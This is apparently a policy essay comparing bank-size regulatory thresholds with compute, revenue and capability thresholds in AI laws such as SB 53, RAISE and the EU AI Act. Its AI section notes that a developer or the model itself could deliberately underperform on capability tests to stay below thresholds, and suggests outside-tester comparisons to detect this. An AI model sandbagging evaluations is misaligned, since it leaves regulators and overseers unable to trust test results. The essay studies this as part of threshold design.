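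The review also described a change in attitude, with examiners telling interviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing one. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. This criticism has little to do with where Congress set the threshold, since examiners can be slow to act at a bank of any size. According to the review, tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would have made the bank more resilient.

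### The reply that the risk was already visible

Examiners could find the bank's interest-rate risk without another test. They had formally criticized its interest-rate modeling in November 2022. At the end of that year, the company disclosed that its held-to-maturity bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their value on its books, a loss almost as large as its total equity.

The old supervisory stress test would probably have missed the problem. The Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario assumed a severe recession in which short-term interest rates fell to nearly zero, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The old capital rules would not have reflected the largest loss either, because they never required banks to count unrealized losses on bonds held to maturity.

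The company repeatedly failed its internal liquidity stress tests in 2022, and the review found that it responded partly by changing the tests' assumptions. Requiring more tests would therefore have helped only if examiners had then forced the bank to act on the results.

A second review, commissioned from the Starling Advisory Group by Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, gives more weight to the examiners' role. It found that examiners were slow to act, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) describes the findings as preliminary. Bowman used them to argue that committees had delayed decisions and that the official responsible for supervision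 in Washington did not control the regional Reserve Banks that carried it out.

Each review suited the official behind it, since Barr wanted stricter rules and Bowman wanted to reorganize supervision. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, made this complaint about Barr's review in the House Financial Services Committee's *Full Committee Highlights Policy Alignment with Prudential Regulators*, calling it "limited" and saying that officials had used it to justify burdens unrelated to the failure. However, the two reviews largely agree that examiners saw serious problems and acted too late, and differ more over why.

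### Would it have met the full liquidity requirement?

The most specific dispute is over the liquidity coverage ratio, which the earlier table described as a minimum share of liquid assets:

liquidity coverage ratio = assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash ÷ net cash expected to leave in a stressful 30 days

A bank subject to the full requirement needs a ratio of at least 100%. Silicon Valley Bank did not have to meet any version of it, because the ratio applies to Category IV banks only if they have at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding.

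Barr's review estimated that the company would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. Bill Nelson, chief economist of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, calculated in March 2023 that the company would have had enough.

The answer depends heavily on how one classifies the deposits. The rule assumes that 40% of a typical company's uninsured deposits will leave within 30 days, but only 25% if the company needs the account for payroll, payments or similar services. Take a bank with $150 billion of uninsured business deposits, roughly what Silicon Valley Bank had, and suppose that $45 billion of its assets count as liquid:

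| Treatment of the deposits | Expected outflow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | $60.0 billion | 75% |
| All tied to services | $37.5 billion | 120% |

This bank would pass if about two-thirds of the deposits were tied to services. The Federal Reserve had confidential data about the company's accounts, which is a reason to trust its estimate over one made from public filings.

Even if the review's estimate is right, the pre-2018 rules might not have exposed a shortfall. They applied the full ratio to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. Other banks above $50 billion had a lighter version, which reduced the expected outflow by 30%. Under that version, a ratio of 91% becomes about 130%, and 83% becomes about 119%. The company would have passed the lighter version comfortably, so it would have fallen short only if its foreign exposure had brought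 it under the full one.

Meeting the liquidity requirement would not have enabled the bank to survive the run either. Depositors withdrew or were expected to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days, far more than the rule requires a bank to cover for a month. A better argument for the requirement is that extra liquid assets might have reassured depositors before the run began. But long-term Treasury bonds count as liquid assets, so the bank could have met the requirement while keeping much of the interest-rate risk that frightened depositors.

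The failure is therefore weak evidence that restoring the $50 billion threshold would have saved the bank. It is stronger evidence that the failure of a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets can harm the wider financial system, because the government invoked an exception for threats to that system to protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including the uninsured ones.

### The case for indexing

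Supporters of higher thresholds also make an argument that does not depend on what went wrong in 2023. A fixed dollar amount shrinks relative to prices and the economy, so they want the thresholds to rise automatically. Bowman proposed a method in a speech reported in American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks*: "A simple solution would be to adjust thresholds by nominal GDP." Nominal GDP is the value of a country's output at current prices, so it rises with both inflation and real growth.

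American nominal GDP was about $15.0 trillion in 2010 and $30.8 trillion in 2025. Consumer prices rose by about 48% over the same period. The original thresholds would have changed as follows:

| Threshold in 2010 | Scaled by consumer prices to 2025 | Scaled by nominal GDP to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | About $15 billion | About $20 billion |
| $50 billion | About $74 billion | About $102 billion |

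The calculation supports raising the $10 billion threshold much more strongly than raising the $100 billion one. Relative to the economy, the debit cap and CFPB examination now start at banks half as large as in 2010. But the $50 billion threshold, scaled by GDP, would only now have reached the $100 billion that Congress chose in 2018. The scaled figure that year was about $69 billion, so the 2018 Act raised the threshold by much more than the economy had grown.

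Banks prefer a later starting point, 2019. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked the Federal Reserve to adjust the large-bank categories for growth since that year and then index them automatically, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026). The $100 billion threshold would rise to about $143 billion, the $250 billion threshold to about $357 billion and the $700 billion threshold to about $1 trillion. Adjusting from 2019 makes sense only if the thresholds were right for that year's economy, which is part of the dispute over Silicon Valley Bank.

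The best index for a threshold also depends on the rule it triggers. A threshold meant to identify banks whose failure could damage the economy could reasonably grow with the economy. One meant to spare small banks the fixed cost of a compliance department would be better tied to wages or prices. The threshold for the debit fee cap protects smaller issuers' income, and neither kind of index clearly suits that purpose.

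Indexing would leave the cliff in place. It would help a bank that grows only as fast as the economy, but a faster-growing bank would still reach the threshold and have a reason to stop below it. Adjusting the threshold only every five years could also encourage banks to delay growth. If nominal GDP grew by 5% a year, a $10 billion threshold would rise to about $12.8 billion after five years, so a bank with $9.9 billion and a year to go could avoid the duties by not growing until then. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, also objected in the Bloomberg article that a moving threshold would make mergers harder to plan.

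Regulators could instead classify banks by what they do. In a 2025 Kansas City Fed bulletin, W. Blake Marsh compared the $10 billion convention for community banks with the FDIC's broader research definition. The two differed by about 2,000 banks in the 1980s but by only 204 in recent years. Marsh concluded that asset thresholds may be the best compromise, because detailed definitions cost more to apply and can cause disputes. But the comparison is weaker evidence about the few banks near $10 billion, because it covers the whole industry, and most banks are so small that any definition would classify them the same way.

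### What regulators and Congress have proposed

The FDIC has gone furthest in indexing thresholds. Its final rule of November 2025 raised a number of thresholds in its own regulations and tied them to consumer prices, with adjustments normally every two years. A bank now needs a yearly independent audit once it has $1 billion in assets, up from $500 million, and an auditor's report on its financial controls at $5 billion, up from $1 billion. The rule does not change the thresholds for the debit cap and CFPB examination, because those are set by statute.

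The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed a much larger increase on December 23, 2025. Its Heightened Standards, adopted in 2014, require large banks to have a detailed system for managing risk and a board that oversees it. The proposal would raise the asset threshold for these standards from $50 billion to $700 billion and reduce the number of organizations covered from 31 to five, according to a Mayer Brown note on Mondaq. The agency could still apply the standards to a smaller bank that it considered highly complex or risky. Growth in nominal GDP since 2014 would justify a threshold of only about $87 billion. The agency mainly argues instead that such prescriptive rules may be worth their cost only at the largest and most complex banks.

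The Federal Reserve has announced plans to change the thresholds that it has not yet published as proposals. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Fed was working on a plan to raise the thresholds for stricter capital, liquidity and stress-test rules. On October 6, Bowman said that the Board would consider proposals later that year to update fixed thresholds to reflect inflation and economic growth, and then adjust them every five years. She also questioned whether $10 billion was still a suitable limit for treating a lender as a community bank.

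In testimony on December 1, 2026, Bowman described a proposal that was still in development, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The Federal Reserve had therefore not formally proposed new large-bank thresholds by that date, although in July it had proposed higher dollar limits in Regulation O, its rule on loans to a bank's own insiders. The proposal in development would cover regulations that the Federal Reserve issues alone. Taken literally, that would exclude the liquidity coverage ratio and the main capital rules, which it issues jointly with the FDIC and the Comptroller's office.

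Only Congress can change the $10 billion thresholds for the debit cap and CFPB examination. It raised another threshold in a 2026 housing law, which lets healthy banks with less than $6 billion in assets, up from $3 billion, go 18 months between examinations, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026). Bowman (2025), in *Supervision And Regulation*, told a House committee that she supported raising outdated statutory thresholds. At the same hearing, Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky suggested indexing the Durbin Amendment to nominal GDP, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House lawmakers press banking regulators on tailoring, debanking* (2025).

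The House Financial Services Committee has approved a bill, H.R. 6553, to index the thresholds for the large-bank categories. In September, Williams (2026), in *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, reported on another indexing bill from Senator Katie Britt of Alabama. It is unclear whether Britt's bill would cover either of the main duties that apply at $10 billion, and neither duty's threshold had changed by the start of December. Relief from CFPB examination has probably become less likely since Democrats won the House in November. Maxine Waters, who is seeking to chair the committee, wants to restore the bureau's funding and powers, according to National Law Review's *Maxine Waters’ Blueprint for the House Financial Services Committee*.

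### Whether the $100 billion threshold holds back mergers

Banks and their advisers also argue that the higher thresholds discourage regional banks from merging to compete better with the largest banks. According to the Bloomberg article, six regional banks had just under $100 billion in assets in early 2025, and five had between $200 billion and $250 billion. Bloomberg described the merger that created Truist, with more than $500 billion in assets, as a rare case of banks crossing the $250 billion threshold.

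These counts do not show that the thresholds were responsible, because they have no comparison group. If banks become scarcer with size at the rate assumed earlier, about as many should fall between $250 billion and $333 billion as between $200 billion and $250 billion. Five banks in the lower range are evidence of avoidance only if the upper range has clearly fewer. Counts of deals that crossed a threshold have the same weakness, since mergers between banks of this size are rare anyway.

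A proper test would compare possible mergers that would create banks just above $100 billion in assets with similar ones that would create banks just below it, before and after the threshold took effect. There are probably too few to compare. Siedlarek and Wang found that banks rose above $100 billion only five times from 2020 to 2023, whether through mergers or other growth.

Other causes could also explain the lack of deals. The Bloomberg article mentions slow approvals under the Biden administration, the bank failures of 2023 and the fall in bond values when interest rates rose. All of these would have discouraged mergers even between banks far from any threshold. Deals picked up in 2025, although the thresholds had not changed. In July, Pinnacle and Synovus, both well below $100 billion, agreed to form a bank with about $116 billion in assets. In October, Huntington agreed to buy Cadence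 and Fifth Third agreed to buy Comerica, and each deal would take the buyer past $250 billion. Faster approvals seem to explain the change better than the thresholds do, although the buyers may also have expected looser rules.

Crossing a threshold raises a bank's costs, but not clearly by enough to stop a good merger. Huntington began preparing for the $250 billion threshold in 2022, when it had $170 billion in assets, and estimated the added expense at $50 million to $100 million a year. That is about 0.02% to 0.05% of the $210 billion in assets it had in early 2025.

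U.S. Bancorp is better evidence of avoidance. It had $559 billion in assets when it agreed in 2021 to buy Union Bank's regional business, which would add $133 billion and bring it close to $700 billion. After completing the purchase, it sold assets, partly to stay out of the stricter category, and planned to remain below $700 billion until at least 2027. Even in this case, the threshold limited the bank's size but did not prevent the purchase.

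A threshold can also encourage large mergers, as the one at $10 billion did. Andy Barr complained that the debit cap and other rules at that size push growing banks to expand rapidly. Raising the $100 billion threshold would make mergers that create banks just over $100 billion more attractive and remove one reason for larger mergers, so the total number of mergers could rise or fall.

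## What the bank record implies for AI duties triggered by capability

Laws on advanced AI also attach duties to thresholds. Most of these thresholds depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and several add the developer's yearly revenue. AI companies have also set themselves thresholds based on capability, meaning what a model can do. The evidence from banks applies fairly directly to revenue thresholds but much less directly to capability thresholds, because a developer can change a test result without changing the model.

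### Where the legal duties begin

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's annotated *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent.

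California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses a compute threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law, sets out two levels of duty. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

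New York's RAISE Act originally used spending instead of revenue, covering developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Illinois adopted the same thresholds in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

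| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | Review of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None | The Commission can amend them |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million | Yearly recommendations from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | $500 million | Yearly recommendations from 2029 |

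The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. New York assigns oversight to an office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, and bills large developers for the cost. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

### Capability thresholds that developers set themselves

The state laws require each large developer to define its own capability thresholds and explain how it will assess its models against them, but they do not specify a test result at which a model becomes dangerous.

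OpenAI and Anthropic had such thresholds before California passed its law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level in an area such as cybersecurity, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also requires stronger safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

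The companies adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but the new laws make them partly enforceable. California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. New York's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

If bank law worked this way, each bank would choose the asset size at which its stress tests began, and its regulator would enforce that choice. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets could keep growing without stress tests by setting its threshold at $12 billion. California requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes a self-serving change easier to notice but does not prevent it.

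### How bank assets compare with AI measures

| | Bank assets | Training compute | Revenue | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | The bank, under accounting rules that examiners check | The developer | The developer, under accounting rules | The developer, sometimes with outside testers |
| How often | Every quarter | Once per model, plus later modifications | Every year | Usually before a release |
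| Cost of staying below | Lost profit on loans and securities | A weaker model, unless other methods make up for it | Lost sales | A weaker model, or only a weaker test |
| Whether crossing is reversible | Yes, by selling assets | Not for a model that already exists | Yes, in a later year | Only by retraining or withdrawing the model |
| How well it tracks risk | Roughly | Roughly, and less well as training methods change | Poorly | Best in principle, if the tests are good |

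Regulators find compute appealing for some of the same reasons as bank assets. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes it as relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and strongly correlated with capability among models of the same type. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large training runs need so many chips and so much energy that regulators can track which companies are preparing them. Regulators can also roughly predict the result from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it.

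Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that both advantages may be fading. OpenAI's o1 model improved on earlier models partly by using more compute to answer each question, which a count of training compute leaves out. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

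Compute is also harder to count than it looks. Developers often train a model on data that another model has generated, and the operations used to generate it may or may not count. The EU's count includes them, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's reprint of part of the Act. The three state laws mention the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications, but not generated data. Suppose a developer uses the following amounts:

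original training run = 9.0 × 10^25 operations

reinforcement learning = 0.5 × 10^25 operations

generating training data = 1.5 × 10^25 operations

The total is 11 × 10^25 with the generated data, which is above the state threshold, and 9.5 × 10^25 without it, which is below. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar problems with failed training runs and with models that keep learning after release. Banks also have some room to rearrange what counts, since a group with two charters can avoid CFPB examination, but accountants have had much longer to settle what an asset is.

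A developer whose planned model was only slightly above a compute threshold could stay just below it with little loss of performance. Suppose each doubling of compute cuts a model's prediction errors by 3.4%. With 10% less compute, the developer's model would make about 0.5% more errors, which better data might offset. But if competitors used ten times as much compute as the developer, its model would make about 12% more errors than theirs. Developers would therefore probably stay below a compute threshold only temporarily, as most banks near $10 billion did.

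A bank can fall back below $10 billion by selling loans, but a developer cannot undo a training run. California's definition covers anyone who "has trained" a model above the compute threshold, so a single run seems to make a company a frontier developer permanently. The company could still fall below the revenue threshold and no longer have the heavier duties.

A fast-growing developer has little reason to hold its revenue below a $500 million threshold. If it had $450 million in revenue and expected 60% growth, it would reach $720 million the next year. Stopping at $500 million would mean giving up $220 million in sales to avoid duties that might cost, for example, $5 million. Banks near $10 billion in assets typically grew by less than 10% a year, so they gave up much less by waiting. A developer on track for $505 million in revenue might still delay a $6 million contract from December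 to January to stay below the threshold for another year. Old National similarly kept full debit fees for another year by finishing 2013 below $10 billion.

Revenue is also a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. A well-funded company can train a powerful model before it has many customers, and a model it uses only internally may bring in no revenue. New York's original spending test would have covered such a company sooner than a revenue test would. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a threshold of $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development, including spending planned for the current year.

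### A smaller bank and a lower test score

When a bank sells $300 million of loans and repays deposits, it reduces its size, which is what the law is meant to measure, though it may not become safer. An AI model, however, can score low on a capability test without being less capable.

A test shows that a model can do at least as well as it did under the conditions of the test. Better instructions, extra tools or more attempts may bring out abilities that the first test missed. Suppose a company's threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and its model has a 20% chance of completing any task on one try. If each attempt is independent, the score depends on how many attempts the testers allow:

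three attempts = 1 − 0.8³ = 49%

four attempts = 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

The same model can test below a capability threshold when given three attempts and above it when given four. The developer can defend either number of attempts, because no accounting standard sets how hard testers must try. The developer, or the model itself, could also deliberately lower the model's performance on the test.

The cost estimates from bank bunching therefore have no equivalent for capability tests. Alvero and colleagues inferred the cost of the rules from the profit banks would give up to avoid them, but a developer that stops at three attempts gives up almost nothing. A cluster of scores just below 50% would not show that the duties were expensive, because even cheap duties could cause widespread avoidance.

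Silicon Valley Bank's internal stress tests are a better comparison for AI duties triggered by capability than banks with $9.9 billion in assets. The bank could improve the reported result by changing the tests' assumptions, while the danger to depositors stayed the same.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the related objection that legal duties triggered directly by dangerous capabilities would give developers "perverse incentives" to avoid investigating and disclosing what their models can do. This would be especially harmful now, because the public relies on the same companies for much of its information about AI risks. The objection is persuasive where the developer decides whether to test, but weaker where the law already requires it to test and publish the results on some other basis, such as its compute or revenue.

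The state laws partly separate the two steps. Compute and revenue determine which developers must assess their models, and the results determine which safeguards those developers apply. Bank regulation has the same structure at $100 billion in assets, where a bank becomes subject to the supervisory stress test and the result helps set its capital requirement. But the Federal Reserve runs that test and chooses the scenario, while the AI laws leave the tests and the capability thresholds largely to the developer.

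Illinois's audits narrow this difference but don't remove it. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. However, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer that faithfully carried out a weak testing plan could pass.

### What developers have done so far

OpenAI's decisions count against the simplest version of the avoidance argument. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biological and chemical risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. In February 2026 it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. A company trying to stay below its thresholds would have used the uncertainty in both cases to argue that the system had not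 reached High.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, although it had not established that the model required them.

These cases are still weak evidence about how often developers avoid thresholds. Dozens of banks crossed $10 billion while others bunched below it, so a few crossings do not rule out avoidance elsewhere. OpenAI also wrote the duties it accepted, and a company can still release a model rated High if it has safeguards. Assuming that a model has crossed the threshold can take less work than proving that it has not. A developer might also gain from the rating, since customers may take it as a sign of a powerful product, whereas banks do not attract depositors by becoming subject to the debit fee cap.

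Outsiders can also see more clearly when a model crosses a threshold than when it falls just short. A developer's report that a model narrowly missed the High threshold looks much the same whether the testing was thorough or superficial.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to keep models just below compute thresholds, but they do not name one that has. They cite o1-mini and o3-mini as capable models that probably fell below 10^26 operations. OpenAI had a good commercial reason to make small models, because they are cheaper to run. It also had no duties to avoid under SB 1047, the California bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, because the bill never became law. The two models are more like a bank that stays at $9.8 billion because demand is weak than one that limits its growth to stay under $10 billion.

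It is also early to expect clear cases of avoidance. Kay and colleagues found none in bank data that ended in 2012, while studies covering later years found bunching at $10 billion. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and some of Illinois's main duties begin a year later.

### Why developers are too few for a bunching test

Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies developing frontier systems at five to ten. The evidence at the $50 billion threshold was already weak because one or two banks could change the result, and there are even fewer frontier AI developers than there were banks near that size.

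Counting models instead of companies helps only a little. With ten models near a threshold before a law and ten after it, the two cumulative distributions would have to differ by at least 70 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. With five before and five after, the difference would be significant only if the two groups did not overlap at all. Morgan and Yang found a gap of 29 points for banks at $10 billion.

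The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations should grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exist today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But many of those models will probably come from the same few developers and far exceed the compute threshold. Models from one company are no more independent of each other than quarterly reports from one bank. Training methods also change so quickly that the distribution of models before a law would be a poor guide to what the distribution would later have been without it.

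For capability, a more practical test would compare developers' scores with those of outside testers who have equal access to the same models. It would suggest avoidance if developers scored their models lower than the outside testers did when the models were close to a threshold, but not when they were far from one (the placebo test). This would need fewer models than a bunching test because each model would have two scores. It would fail if the outside testers missed the same abilities as the developers.

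### Whether AI companies should be regulated like banks

Ball and Ramakrishnan draw on financial regulation both for their choice of threshold and for their argument that the law should regulate large developers as organizations instead of regulating each model. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking, because an AI system's safety depends on how its developer monitors it, guards its secrets and vets its employees. A test of the model alone would miss a dishonest employee who sabotages the developer's security systems.

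The comparison supports supervising the developer, but it does not show which threshold to use. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a threshold high enough to spare small companies could miss dangerous models if the relevant capabilities spread. This is a larger problem for AI than for banking. Falling costs cannot give a bank with $1 billion in assets the balance sheet of a $1 trillion bank, but in a few years they may let a small developer train a model that only the largest companies can train today. California's legislature accepted this point in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

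Lawfare has published a proposal for another institution borrowed from finance, a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind all frontier developers. A government supervisor and the federal courts would hear appeals. Critics expect such a body either to serve the industry or to stifle it, and the proposal relies on the body's governance to prevent both. The proposal would still need a definition of a frontier developer, so the threshold problem would remain. But the body could set common testing rules, which would make it harder for a developer to limit a test to three attempts because a fourth would put its model over the threshold.

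### Which design lessons the bank evidence supports

The easiest lesson to apply to AI is to count affiliates together. The debit cap counts a bank's assets together with its affiliates', and the state AI laws combine affiliates' revenue. New York and Illinois also treat a group of people or companies acting together as one person. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already have ways to look past artificial company structures, and that there are so few frontier developers that an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

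This rule would not reach companies linked only by contract. Fintechs kept the higher debit fees by signing contracts with small banks, without becoming their affiliates. A large technology company could similarly fund a small AI developer that it does not control, or buy services from it. The developer would still be subject to the compute threshold, but its partner's revenue would not count toward the $500 million. To cover such arrangements, regulators would have to look at who pays for the model and who benefits from it, as well as who owns the developer.

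Averaging assets over four quarters stops a bank from escaping a duty by shrinking for a few days in December. But averaging several capability tests would let weak results cancel out a strong one. Because a test is more likely to miss an ability than to show one that doesn't exist, the highest credible result is a better guide than the average. Long averaging periods can also delay stricter rules, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. A revenue test based on the preceding calendar year has a similar delay.

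Developers also change models after release, by training them further or adding tools. California requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but lets the developer explain how it decides which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require disclosures at regular intervals, covering everything the developer is training, storing or using. Developers would then have less room to time a test or describe a major change as a minor one, and the disclosures would be closer to a bank's quarterly reports.

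If regulators can designate companies or models below the threshold, companies gain less by staying below it. For example, if crossing would cost a company $5 million a year, and it has a 40% chance of being designated while below, staying below saves it an expected $3 million a year. The EU can designate models this way, using criteria that include a model's size, training data, compute and types of input and output (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The bank evidence for such a power is mostly indirect. The tailoring framework put Northern Trust in a stricter category because of its cross-border activity, which shows that a second measure can identify banks that asset size alone would miss. But no study has established that discretion reduces bunching, and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were slow to use the powers they had.

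The bank record more strongly supports regular review, since the $10 billion threshold has stayed the same while prices have risen and the economy has grown. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold on its own, citing improvements in algorithms and hardware, while California requires only a yearly reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The think tank wants Congress to order a federal definition that is based on capabilities and changes as AI advances.

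Reviewing an AI threshold is harder than indexing a bank threshold, because an AI threshold can become too high for one purpose and too low for another. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations in 2026 would need 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029. A regulator worried about that capability would have to cut the threshold to an eighth. A regulator that wanted to cover only the most advanced developers would probably have to raise it as the largest training runs grew. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on the frontier, which suggests raising the threshold. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. Those requirements favor compute and revenue over capability, which a developer may not know until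 it has trained and tested the model.

The main reason to spread duties over several thresholds is that firms have more incentive to stay below a threshold when many duties start there at once. The bank evidence adds some support, because bunching was clearer at $10 billion, where several duties began, than at $250 billion, where existing duties mostly became stricter. Banks also did not bunch below the $1 billion threshold under the Community Reinvestment Act, which suggests that a new duty deters banks less if they already have the systems for it.

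California's two levels may have a similar effect. A developer must publish reports and disclose incidents even before it crosses $500 million in revenue, so it does not have to meet every requirement for the first time at once. Illinois adds a yearly audit at the same revenue threshold, but the requirement begins 90 days after a developer is first covered. A smaller audit at a lower revenue level would reduce the jump in requirements at $500 million, but it would impose costs on companies that are now exempt.

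OpenAI's framework already separates High from Critical capability and cybersecurity from biology, so no single test result triggers every safeguard. Dividing the levels further would make less depend on each result but give developers more results to dispute.
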